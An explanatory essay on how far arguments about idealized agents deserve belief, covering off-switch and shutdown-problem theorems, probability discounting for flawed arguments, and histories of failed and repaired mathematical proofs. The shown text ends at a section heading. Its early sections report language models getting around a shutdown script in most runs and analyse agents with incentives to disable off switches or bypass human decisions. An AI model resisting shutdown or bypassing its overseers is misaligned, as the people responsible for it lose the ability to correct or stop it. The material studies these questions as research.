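# How Much Weight Semi-Formal Arguments About Idealized Agents Deserve

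## Semi-formal arguments and the ways they can fail

A semi-formal argument uses definitions, models or theorems to reach a conclusion about the real world, but its author argues for at least one step in prose instead of proving it. Much of the theory of advanced artificial intelligence consists of such arguments. Many of them concern an idealized agent, a mathematical decision-maker that is perfect in some respect, such as always choosing the best available action. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the agent in traditional models as separate from its environment, able to model that environment in every detail, and never having to reason about itself. No real machine is like that, and people disagree about how far such arguments should change anyone's beliefs about real machines.

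A standard example is an expected utility maximizer with an off switch. Such an agent gives each outcome a number (its utility) and picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average. Suppose its goal is to fetch coffee, so the utility is 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if not. If left running, it succeeds 90% of the time, but there is a 20% chance that somebody switches it off first. Leaving the switch alone gives an expected utility of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If the agent can disable the switch without reducing its chance of success, doing so gives 0.9, so it disables the switch. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Nothing in the calculation depends on coffee, so it takes only a small step to claim that an agent that maximizes any goal will want to stay switched on. The claim that people will have trouble switching off advanced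 AI needs a longer argument, which is made entirely in prose.

*Unbounded analysis*, an article on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, uses chess to explain why it can be useful to study agents that nobody can build. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how to play perfectly by searching every line of legal moves to the end of the game. No physical computer could do this, and another 47 years passed before Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. But Shannon understood what sort of work a chess program has to do, unlike Edgar Allan Poe, who argued in 1836 that no arrangement of gears could play chess. The article acknowledges that results from unrealistic set-ups may not carry over to real ones, and that nobody can catch mistakes by running the code.

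Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, gives a more practical reason: powerful agents do not exist yet, and building one to experiment on would be too dangerous. A commenter on his essay objects that humans and current AI models do exist, and that there is little reason to trust a theory of agents about later ones if it doesn't apply to either. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, identify four justifications for the work, ranging from the modest claim that it is of some use to the very ambitious claim that a theory of rationality could predict what an arbitrary agent will do. The critics they cite reply that good reasoning may be too messy for a precise theory, or that even a precise one would take too many resources to apply to a practical system.

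### Three places to go wrong

A derivation error is a failure inside the model, where the conclusion does not follow from the premises. The coffee calculation is correct, but its result does not generalize to "any goal". An agent whose goal is to be off is a simple counterexample, a case that meets the claim's premises but violates its conclusion. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) provides a more interesting one. Its robot has the goal of doing whatever a human wants but is uncertain what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch the robot off.

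Suppose the robot thinks its plan is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Waiting for the human to decide is worth 8, because a rational human who knows her own preferences stops the plan only when it is bad. A robot that maximizes expected utility therefore waits and leaves its off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, with a rational human, waiting is never worse than acting or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. A robot that is certain of the human's preferences loses this incentive if the human is less than perfectly rational.

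In an interpretation error, the formal result is correct but weaker than the prose claim someone draws from it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that is easy to misread this way. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to get with its shutdown button unpressed will reliably prevent the button from being pressed, while an agent with the opposite preference will press the button itself. Summarizing this as "agents resist shutdown" leaves out the condition that the agent prefers the unpressed outcome, which the theorems on power-seeking are meant to establish.

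Thorstad finds a similar gap between premise and conclusion in the informal version. Its usual premise is that survival helps with a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, but the worry is about an AI that nobody can switch off when it is about to cause an existential catastrophe. An agent may have several goals, and some of them, such as respect for human preferences, may weigh against survival. A catastrophe would also set back many goals. So the argument needs further premises about what the agent wants and how strongly.

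An application error occurs when the real system does not meet the model's assumptions. Reassuring arguments are as prone to this as alarming ones. The off-switch theorem, for example, assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption but keeps the rational human and the shared goal. In its example, an AI has code for deleting files. Only the AI can see whether the code is legacy or modern, and only the human can see whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. All four combinations are equally likely. Legacy code is worth +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, while modern code is worth −5 on version 1.0 and +5 on version 2.0.

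If the AI always asks first, the human's best reply is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of 1. If it runs legacy code without asking, and asks only about modern code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 1.75. Under the best pair of policies (rules that fix which action each agent takes in each situation), the AI therefore sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational human whose goals it shares. Garber and colleagues proved that telling the human more, the obvious fix, can make the AI defer less.

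The coffee argument may also fail in application, since real models may not maximize anything. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked language models the same questions many times and split their errors into bias, meaning mistakes that repeat, and variance, meaning mistakes that differ between attempts. Variance made up a larger share of the errors the longer the models reasoned or acted. Larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. These results are limited evidence against the picture of a machine steadily pursuing a wrong goal, because the models date from 2025 and inconsistent answers to exam questions don't establish that a model has no goals.

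Some real models have resisted shutdown. Thorstad reviews an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a list of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the script in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to comply, the resistance disappeared. Unclear instructions seem to explain much of this behavior. The coffee argument doesn't address unclear instructions, so its conclusion can be partly true for reasons that have little to do with the argument.

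### From an argument to a degree of belief

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out how to reason with an argument that may contain a flaw. Their subject was physical catastrophe, in particular the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. When a safety report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, that figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Write X for the claim and A for the argument, and read the upright bar as "given that":

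P(X) = P(X | A sound) × P(A sound) + P(X | A unsound) × P(A unsound)

Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the report has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it does. The probability of disaster is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Doubt about an argument raises a very low estimate and, as Ord and colleagues note, also lowers a very high one.

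If someone finds a flaw in A, the probability of X becomes P(X | A unsound), from the second half of the formula, which depends on the other evidence. The flaw does not show that X is false. If the coffee argument turned out to be unsound, for example, the shutdown experiments would still count as evidence.

Ord and colleagues say an argument can fail because its theory is inadequate, its model is inadequate or its calculation is wrong. Wrong calculations are derivation errors, and inadequate theories and models are mostly application errors. Arguments about idealized agents also need a separate category for interpretation errors, which this scheme lacks.

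To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose an argument A has a 0.9 chance of being free of derivation errors, a 0.8 chance of being free of interpretation errors given that, and a 0.5 chance of being free of application errors given both. It is then sound with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. If P(X | A sound) is 0.95 and P(X | A unsound) is 0.30, belief in X should be 0.95 × 0.36 + 0.30 × 0.64 = 0.534, compared with 0.95 for a reader who takes the argument at face value.

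| Input | Value | Belief in X if the input is 0.1 lower | Belief in X if the input is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No derivation error | 0.9 | 0.508 | 0.560 |
| No interpretation error | 0.8 | 0.505 | 0.593 |
| No application error | 0.5 | 0.487 | 0.768 |
| P(X given A sound) | 0.95 | 0.498 | 0.552 |
| P(X given A unsound) | 0.30 | 0.470 | 0.982 |

A one-point change in P(X | A unsound) affects belief in X more than a one-point change in any other input, although P(X | A unsound) does not depend on the quality of the argument. Its weight is 0.64, the probability that the argument is unsound. Of the three errors, an error in application matters most because it is the most likely. Certainty about the derivation would raise belief in X only from 0.534 to 0.560.

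A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. It can remove nearly all doubt about the derivation, but not about whether the definitions fit the world.

### The objection to multiplying doubts

Many people distrust this kind of calculation. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem the multiple-stage fallacy, and his main example was the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast for Donald Trump. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and multiplied these to get about 2%. By March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's method then implied a 25% chance that he would pass the remaining two, while his chance on prediction markets was 74%.

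Yudkowsky blames three habits. People multiply probabilities without properly imagining that the earlier stages have already happened, they overlook other routes to the same outcome, and they avoid probabilities near 0 or 1, so a long enough list of stages makes anything look improbable. A dialogue titled *generalization and the multiple stage fallacy* illustrates the last habit. If a claim whose true probability is 0.9 is split into 24 steps, and each step is given a confident-sounding 0.95, the product is 0.29. To get back to 0.9, each step would need a probability of about 0.996, which few people are willing to assign.

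The usual reply is that the multiplication is a theorem of probability, so it cannot be the mistake. A commenter under the dialogue blames poor conditioning and treating optional stages as required. Yudkowsky had cited Kaufman's estimate of the odds of reviving frozen bodies as an egregious case. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) answered that his figures were conditional all along. He added that businesses routinely use this method to estimate how many visitors will become customers, and do better than by guessing the total. He granted that it is really hard to imagine having already been surprised three times and to set the fourth number accordingly.

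The formula limits how far extra doubts can lower belief in X. Trump had to get through every one of Silver's stages to win, but X can be true even if A is unsound. If the argument in the illustration has two dozen steps at 0.95 each, it is sound with probability 0.29, yet belief in X falls only to 0.49. Adding more doubts cannot lower that belief below 0.30.

The objection still has force in two places. First, errors are correlated, because a team careful enough to get its proof right is probably also careful about what it claims for the proof. If the 0.8 for interpretation was a figure for teams in general, the figure for teams with a correct derivation should be higher. At 0.9, belief in X rises to 0.563.

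Some errors in an argument can be repaired. Ord and colleagues recount that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in its safety argument. The argument relied on the Earth's survival as evidence that such collisions are safe, but observers would find themselves on a surviving planet even in a universe where most planets are destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this in the same paper and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

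P(X | A unsound) should account for such repairs. If half of all flaws could be repaired to give an argument as strong as the original, that probability would be 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.625, and belief in X would be 0.742 instead of 0.534. Much of the discount therefore depends on how often flaws can be repaired, which nobody can determine without looking at past cases.

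## Accepted mathematical proofs that failed, and what was saved

Mathematics is the easiest field in which to see how often people can repair a flawed argument. A theorem is about mathematical objects, not the world, so application errors mostly don't arise. Its statement is also precise enough that someone can often settle later whether it was true, even if the original proof failed.

### Kempe's two swaps

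In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that regions sharing a border differ. He supposed that some maps need five colors and considered one with the fewest regions. Every map has a region with at most five neighbors. Removing that region leaves a smaller map that four colors can cover, so Kempe had to show that the region could be put back without a fifth color. This is easy if its neighbors use at most three colors, because it can take an unused one, but harder if they use all four.

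He used what mathematicians now call Kempe chains. A red-green chain, for example, consists of a red region and every region that you can reach from it by passing through red and green regions only. As *Brooks' Theorem and Beyond* (2014) explains, exchanging the two colors along the whole chain gives another valid coloring. The proof correctly handles a missing region with four neighbors, which are red, blue, green and yellow in order around it. If the red-green chain from the red neighbor doesn't reach the green one, swapping the chain's colors turns the red neighbor green and frees red for the missing region. If the chain does reach the green neighbor, it forms a ring with the missing region, with the blue neighbor on one side and the yellow neighbor on the other. The blue-yellow chain from the blue neighbor then cannot reach the yellow one, so swapping that chain's colors frees blue.

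With five neighbors, one color appears twice. Say they are, in order, red, blue, green, yellow and blue. If the red-green chain from the red neighbor does not reach the green one, or the red-yellow chain does not reach the yellow one, a single swap frees red as before. Otherwise, each chain forms a ring with the missing region. The red-green ring separates the first blue neighbor from the yellow neighbor, and the red-yellow ring separates the second blue neighbor from the green neighbor. Kempe therefore swapped blue with yellow along the chain from the first blue neighbor, and blue with green along the chain from the second. He concluded that neither neighbor was still blue, so the missing region could be colored blue.

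Either swap works alone. But both rings contain red regions, so they can cross. The error is overlooking this crossing, which *A renewal approach to prove the Four Color Theorem unplugged, Part II* (2023) illustrates. Part of the red-yellow ring then lies inside the red-green ring, where the first swap can turn some of its yellow regions blue. That breaks the red-yellow ring around the second blue neighbor, whose blue-green chain can now reach the green neighbor through the gap. If it does, the second swap turns the green neighbor blue, and the missing region is again next to all four colors.

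In 1890, 11 years after Kempe's paper, Percy Heawood published a map on which Kempe's two color swaps interfere with each other. Four colors are still enough for this map, so, as *Snarks from a Kaszonyi perspective* (2013) points out, it was a counterexample to Kempe's argument and not to the theorem. Heawood also used the sound part of the argument to prove that five colors are always enough. With a fifth color, the proof needs only one swap, so the interference can't occur.

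Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-color theorem in 1976, using a computer to work through the cases. According to *Intensive use of computing resources for dominations in grids* (2020), a later computer proof still uses several of Kempe's lemmas and his idea of chains.

### A counterexample that took 15 years to persuade

In 1991 Kapranov and Voevodsky published a theorem about ∞-groupoids, algebraic structures that record the paths in a space, the deformations between paths, the deformations between those, and so on. Roughly, they claimed that a strict kind of ∞-groupoid, in which composition obeys exact equations, can describe every space up to continuous deformation. In October 1998 Carlos Simpson posted a preprint arguing that the claim was false because no such structure describes even the ordinary sphere.

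Simpson could not say which step of Kapranov and Voevodsky's proof was wrong. They had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it did not apply. The two long arguments reached opposite conclusions, and it was unclear which one contained the mistake. Nautilus' *In Mathematics, Mistakes Aren't What They Used to Be* describes Voevodsky sifting through the details for years, still convinced that he was right. He did not accept that the theorem was false until autumn 2013, 22 years after publication. His list of papers, *Publications*, now includes a warning that the error "probably lies in the proof of Lemma 3.4".

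Readers also missed a gap in another of Voevodsky's papers. *Homotopy type theory*, a blog post on the history of that field, recounts that several groups of mathematicians had studied the paper and taken its results for granted before he noticed the gap while lecturing on it in 2000. This time he could prove a weaker statement and recover the main results from it.

A valid counterexample settles a question only once people can check it. A patient reader could check Heawood's map with colored pencils, but Simpson's counterexample was research as difficult as the theorem it refuted. Simpson was also less celebrated than Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal in 2002.

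### Wiles and Hales

Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Within about two months Nicholas Katz, one of the referees, asked about a step that Wiles could not justify. The proof needed an upper bound on the size of a Selmer group, an algebraic object, and his construction for getting it did not work. The long argument reducing Fermat's problem to that bound was sound. Wiles acknowledged the gap publicly that December. In September 1994, working with his former student Richard Taylor, he realized that a method he had abandoned could replace the broken step. The *Annals of Mathematics* published the repaired proof in 1995.

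Anthropic has since produced a 13-million-line formal proof of the theorem in Lean and asked the mathematician Kevin Buzzard to look at it. His post on the Xena blog, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), reports that his own computer ran out of memory and that he had to borrow a 96-core machine to compile the code.

Katz's questions came so quickly because he was checking the manuscript line by line and could ask its author about it. Thomas Hales's referees had a harder job checking a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges. Hales and Samuel Ferguson completed the proof in 1998. It had a long mathematical text and, according to *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009), three major pieces of computer code. Twelve referees worked on it for several years and reported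 that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify all of it. The full proof did not appear in print until 2006.

Nobody had found a fatal step, but Hales wanted more than 99% certainty, and in January 2003 he announced a project to have proof assistants check everything. He and his collaborators finished in 2014, and *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015) describes the result. The main statement rests on three claims that need heavy computation, and a computer can check in about five hours that they imply the conjecture. The team worked from a new version of the proof that Hales had written for the purpose, not from the 1998 text. The formal check therefore makes the theorem nearly certain but doesn't show that every step of the original was right.

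### How often published proofs are wrong

For a long time the evidence on error rates was anecdotal. In his essay *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013), Hales repeats a remark by Ralph Boas, a former executive editor of *Mathematical Reviews*, that proofs are wrong "half the time". Hales adds that wrong proofs of true statements are too common to catalogue. Fermat's Last Theorem alone attracted more than a thousand between 1908 and 1912. In *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021), Brent collects mistakes by eminent mathematicians, some of his own, and one from a refereed journal that led at least one later author into further errors. Such collections illustrate the kinds of mistakes that occur but don't measure how common they are.

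Since 2025, people have used AI to check papers in bulk. *From Euler to Today* (Rivin, 2025) describes the largest early attempt, in which a system worked out its own proofs and compared them with those in the papers. The share of papers it flagged ranged from 3.6% in geometric topology to 13.6% in history and overview. Rivin's counts for the five fields add up to 4,917 flagged papers out of 48,996, or 10%.

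That figure deserves little trust. Rivin gives the total number of papers as over 37,000 in one place and over 65,000 in another, and the error rate for category theory as both 6.1% and 0%. He also doesn't say how many of the flags a human confirmed. The system flagged seven papers by Leonhard Euler, and for four of them its verdict was that Euler and the AI were both wrong. It also found fault with a paper by Dirichlet on primes in arithmetic progressions, whose main theorem is certainly true.

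In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) reports using AI to check a few dozen published papers in his own areas over several months. The AI reported mistakes in five of them, and he checked every report himself and found that all five were real. One was in a 2023 paper he co-wrote, where the proof of Theorem 17 describes certain transformations incorrectly, though the theorem still seems to hold with the right description. Other reports gave counterexamples, so those theorems were false as stated. The sample is tiny, and he does not know how many mistakes the AI missed.

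Google DeepMind released a much bigger collection, Formal Papers, in early December 2026. Its model Gemini 4 translated the definitions, theorems and proofs of recent papers into Lean. When it could not prove a translated theorem, it sometimes looked for a counterexample and had Lean check it. 新智元's *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026), a Chinese news report, counts 1,109 papers with a refuted key result. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* (2026) counts 27,939 papers in the whole collection, so about 4% had a key result refuted. miho's *Google DeepMind obrací role a nechává AI prověřovat lidskou matematiku*, a Czech report, counts 25,031 papers but gives about the same share. It adds that 75% of the papers have smaller remarks, such as differences in wording.

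The 4% is a share of refuted translations, not of confirmed mistakes. Lean can establish that a counterexample refutes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement is what the paper's author meant. Xena gives an example of how easily the two can differ. A two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem looks right, but in Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so a careless translator could "refute" Fermat this way. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* site warns that humans still need to verify that the translations match the papers, and the project had not contacted the papers' authors before the release.

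The news reports describe four of the flagged papers, and their fates differ:

- A paper on Bayesian learning assumes that a certain loss reaches its minimum. The AI's counterexample is a curve that falls toward zero forever without getting there. The theorems hold once the missing condition is added, and the AI supplied the corrected proof.
- A 2026 paper on quantum computing has four discrepancies in its statements and set-up. Fixing them leaves its algorithm and its complexity result unchanged.
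- In a paper on ergodic theorems, from the *Journal of Modern Dynamics*, certain averages are supposed to approach 1, but in the AI's example their real part stays at one half. The AI repaired this and then found further problems that it could not repair.
- A paper from the 2026 ICALP conference credits an enlarged set of proof rules with extra power. The AI objects that the added rule already follows from the old ones, which casts doubt on three claims. It offers no repair.

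Of these four proofs, two were repaired, one was partly repaired and one was not repaired. This is roughly what the famous cases would suggest, but reporters picked these four because they were interesting.

A formal check can also establish a theorem while missing errors in the written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI asked to formalize a written proof may change the argument until Lean accepts it. They found such a mismatch between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up.

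AI-written mathematics has a short record. OpenAI released 722 papers in October 2026, and Xena reports that three had been retracted by the following month because of a sign error. None of the three came with Lean code. That is 0.4% after about five weeks, which is better treated as a minimum for the share of papers with errors, since Kempe's error took 11 years to surface.

A fair guess from this evidence is that several percent of papers contain a real error in a main result or its proof. No study has measured how many of the affected theorems survive, and many errors go unrecorded. Stoimenow (2012), in *Conduct and Correctness in Mathematical Publishing*, complains that readers who report mistakes are treated as attacking the reputation of authors and journals. Castillo-Ramirez says that corrections mostly remain folklore among experts.

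### The dispute over unproved mathematics

In 1993 the mathematical physicist Arthur Jaffe and the topologist Frank Quinn proposed a way to limit the damage. Their article, *Theoretical mathematics*, argues that theorists in physics can do without proof because experiments will test their predictions, but mathematics has no such check. Jaffe and Quinn accepted that speculation is valuable but wanted authors to label it, to call unproved claims conjectures, and to leave a large share of the credit to whoever later supplies the proof.

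Credit matters because a half-proved theorem can stop progress in a subject. Others can't safely build on it, and they get little credit for proving what someone famous has already claimed. Bessis (2026) admits in *The fall of the theorem economy* that he did this. After leaving academia, he announced his best theorem in a remark at the bottom of the last slide of a conference talk. He never wrote down the proof, and now thinks he "killed the incentive for anyone to write it up".

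William Thurston, whose work Jaffe and Quinn had criticized, objects in *On proof and progress in mathematics* that they place all of mathematics on a single scale from speculation to rigor. He thinks the goal is human understanding, and that proofs are only one part of it. Early in his career he proved many theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, and other people left the field. When he turned to three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into teaching others his way of thinking so that they could prove things themselves. He also thinks mathematicians are rather poor at checking a proof's formal correctness but good at sensing where an idea is weak.

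The other replies, in *Responses to “Theoretical Mathematics”*, were mixed. One respondent said that theoretical mathematics already existed under the name “applied mathematics”. Another accused Jaffe and Quinn of wanting to collect a toll on one of the few good bridges between mathematics and physics. In *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, Jaffe and Quinn answered that most mathematicians who wrote to them had been favorable and that the journal had sought out critics. They added that their rules were only for people who want their work to count as mathematics.

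Labeling gaps would have helped with work like Bessis's remark, but not with the proofs of Kempe or of Kapranov and Voevodsky, who believed their proofs were complete and so knew of no gaps to label.

Like Thurston, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) put their faith in readers. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, they argue that mathematicians come to believe a theorem only after people have read, criticized, generalized and absorbed it, and that OpenAI's 722 papers will overwhelm the limited attention available for this. They have a point about attention, but Voevodsky's readers absorbed his mistakes along with the rest of his work. This social process works much better on an idea that many people use in different ways than on a technical lemma that people cite without rereading.

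### An expert who doubted his own proof

Peter Scholze, another Fields medalist, worried about that kind of lemma. He and Dustin Clausen had proved that certain algebraic quantities, which measure how far one structure fails to fit with another, are all zero. Their new theory of "liquid vector spaces" depends on this theorem. On December 5, 2020, in *Liquid tensor experiment*, Scholze challenged users of proof assistants to formalize it.

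Scholze gave his reasons in a passage that Commelin (2023) quotes in a talk. He had spent much of 2019 obsessed with the proof and still had "some small lingering doubts". He believed that nobody else had dared to look at the details. Study groups around the world were reading the theory, but as far as he knew, all of them had stopped before this proof. Other people would use the theorem without checking the proof, so they might never find a mistake in it.

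Johan Commelin, who led the formalization, worried instead that he might spend two years on the project only for everyone to say they already knew the result because Scholze had proved it (Quanta Magazine 2021). He therefore asked Scholze to vouch publicly for the project's importance, which led to the challenge. The team finished on July 14, 2022, a little over 19 months after it began, according to the timeline in Commelin (2022), and confirmed that the theorem was correct.

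Scholze's reputation would have persuaded most readers to accept the theorem, as Voevodsky's had. Unlike Voevodsky, Scholze knew how few people had checked his proof and said so publicly. A reader deciding how far to trust a difficult argument can likewise ask how many people have worked through the hard part.

### Why true statements survive bad proofs

Mathematicians usually believe a statement on other evidence before they can prove it. By 1993 computers had confirmed Fermat's Last Theorem for every exponent up to four million. People had been coloring maps for decades without finding one that needed a fifth color. In the notation of the previous section, P(X | A unsound) was already high, so the failure of one proof removed little of the support for X.

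A statement is less likely to survive the failure of its proof when examples are hard to find. Kapranov and Voevodsky's theorem concerned structures too complicated for anyone to test a few at random. *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* mentions a theorem that Waraskiewicz published in 1937, Choquet generalized in 1944 and Bing refuted in 1948. The theorem was that, among plane shapes of a certain type, only closed loops look the same at every point. Bing's counterexample, the pseudo-arc, is so crooked that nobody would find it by drawing pictures.

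The famous cases also make survival look more common than it is. Proof assistants have now confirmed the four-color theorem, the Kepler conjecture, Fermat's Last Theorem, Scholze's theorem and the classification of finite simple groups, but few people would spend years formalizing a theorem they expected to be false. Survival also often means that somebody added a condition or settled for a weaker result, as Heawood did when he proved that five colors are enough. The revised theorem can't support a later argument that needs the original version.

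Other fields can have their own safeguards, such as experiments in physics. Hales retells a story of Richard Feynman's in which an experiment disagreed with a prediction. The physicists eventually traced the discrepancy to an arithmetic mistake, which they had missed because their calculations were less independent than they were supposed to be.

Arguments about idealized agents often have neither safeguard. Some step is in prose, so no proof assistant can check the whole argument, and the conclusion may be about machines nobody has built or too vague for a single counterexample to refute. Independent support for the conclusion can make a large difference. The made-up argument in the previous section was sound with probability 0.36, and belief in its conclusion came to 0.534, assuming P(X | A unsound) was 0.30. If the conclusion had as much independent support as Fermat's Last Theorem did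 in 1993, and that probability were 0.90, belief would be 0.95 × 0.36 + 0.90 × 0.64 = 0.918.

Evidence that does not come from the argument, such as experiments on existing models, can likewise raise P(X | A unsound) for a claim about AI. Before anyone had a theorem about it, many researchers believed that advanced AI would resist shutdown, much as mathematicians believed Fermat's Last Theorem before it was proved, but the mathematicians had tested millions of exponents. If the researchers' belief came from the same intuitions that later suggested the shutdown theorem's assumptions, it is closer to the second calculation in Feynman's story and adds little to P(X | A unsound).

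## Two trusted conjectures settled in 2026: the exponential time hypothesis and the Riemann hypothesis

A conjecture is a precise mathematical statement that people believe or propose but have not proved. Anyone who believes one relies entirely on evidence other than a proof, such as the decades of map coloring that supported the four-color theorem after Kempe's proof failed. In autumn 2026 AI systems settled two famous conjectures, disproving the exponential time hypothesis, on which computer scientists had built a large body of theory, and proving the Riemann hypothesis.

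### A limit on algorithms

The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is about a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. A puzzle has n true-or-false variables and a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The task is to decide whether any assignment of values to the variables meets every condition. Trying all the assignments takes 2ⁿ steps, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables.

Better methods exist. Gaspers (2019), in *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, gives the record for a randomized algorithm as roughly 1.307ⁿ steps, or 2^(0.386n), which is about 400 billion for 100 variables. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed ETH, which says there is a fixed number c above 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest puzzles. If ETH is true, better algorithms might lower the 0.386, but not below c.

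The strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) concerns puzzles whose conditions involve k variables instead of three. Under SETH, the advantage over trying every possibility disappears as k grows. For any saving ε > 0, there is some k for which no algorithm solves these puzzles in 2^((1−ε)n) steps. SETH implies ETH, so refuting ETH also refutes SETH.

The main evidence for the two hypotheses was that people had tried and failed to find faster algorithms. Gaspers counts more than 50 years of work on such puzzles, with a dedicated journal, a conference and annual competitions. Yet nobody had found even a 1.9999ⁿ algorithm for puzzles with conditions of any length. Vassilevska Williams, in *A Fine-Grained Approach to Algorithms and Complexity*, says that many other important problems also have simple algorithms that nobody has improved in decades.

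The hypotheses also fitted well with other known results. Theorists used them to prove many conditional results, which hold if the hypothesis they assume is true. Many of these showed that the best known algorithm for some other problem is close to the best possible. Impagliazzo and Paturi (2013) considered ETH useful because of this explanatory value. These results also gave some evidence that ETH was true, because a fast enough algorithm for any of those other problems would have refuted it, and the people working on them had not found one.

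### What experts believed

Experts agreed less about these hypotheses than their wide use suggests. The abstract of the Institute for Advanced Study's *A Tutorial on the Likely Worst-Case Complexities of NP-Complete Problems* notes that there was no consensus on either. The best-known doubter, the complexity theorist Ryan Williams, stated in his slides *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* that he believed SETH was false and called this a minority opinion. He told Quanta Magazine (2015) the same.

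Williams later put numbers on his beliefs about the field's major open problems in *Some Estimated Likelihoods for Computational Complexity* (2019). He warned that the numbers were not rigorous and that the comparisons between problems mattered more. He gave P = NP a 20% probability. If P = NP, some algorithm solves 3-SAT in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, which would refute ETH. Anyone who accepts the 20% can therefore give ETH at most 80%.

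Lance Fortnow, who writes the blog Computational Complexity (2018) with Bill Gasarch, thought the 20% should be close to zero. He said Williams's reasoning resembled that of another theorist, Viola, who had observed that the field finds significant new algorithms more often than it proves that none can exist. Fortnow replied that this would happen even if P ≠ NP, because showing that an algorithm exists takes only one example, while showing that none exists means ruling out infinitely many. He added that the field had produced surprising proofs since the early 1990s, but no surprising theorems.

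Fortnow was less sure of the stronger assumptions. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), he listed SETH and the unique games conjecture (roughly, that even approximate answers to certain puzzles are hard to compute) among those that nobody could be completely confident in. He did not expect anyone to disprove them soon.

### The refutation

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced an algorithm that refutes ETH. Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives its running time, leaving out a constant and some minor factors, as 2 to the power n × (log log n)/√(log n). The fraction shrinks toward zero as n grows, so it eventually drops below any positive c. But it shrinks very slowly. With base-2 logarithms, it is 1 when n is 65,536 and one half when n is 2²⁵⁶.

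Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). One of its internal models had found the core of the algorithm on October 16 with no human input. Both companies' algorithms count a puzzle's solutions, which is harder than deciding whether one exists. Anthropic's paper cites the expected work on satisfiability, as well as work on tensor rank and on the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system.

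The list also includes a 2024 result that looks in retrospect like a warning. Björklund and Kaski proved that the asymptotic rank conjecture, which is about tensors, and the set cover conjecture, a hardness assumption much like SETH, could not both be true. Both had seemed plausible, and the result did not show which was false.

The refutation is not in doubt. Both companies supplied Lean proofs, and OpenAI's proves a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. O'Donnell and Kintali posted simpler proofs within two days, and a month later Cook (2026) reported an even simpler one in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. OpenAI arranged for Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams to verify and study its proof. The *Message to the TCS Community on ETH*, written by theorists whom the company had told in advance, invited their colleagues to take part.

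OpenAI's algorithm doesn't help anyone solve an actual puzzle. Using the settings in OpenAI's paper, Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every assignment on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The observable universe contains only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Anyone who used ETH to argue that no computer will quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle with a thousand variables was relying on a false premise, but OpenAI's algorithm gives them no reason to drop the conclusion.

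### Theorems that begin with "if"

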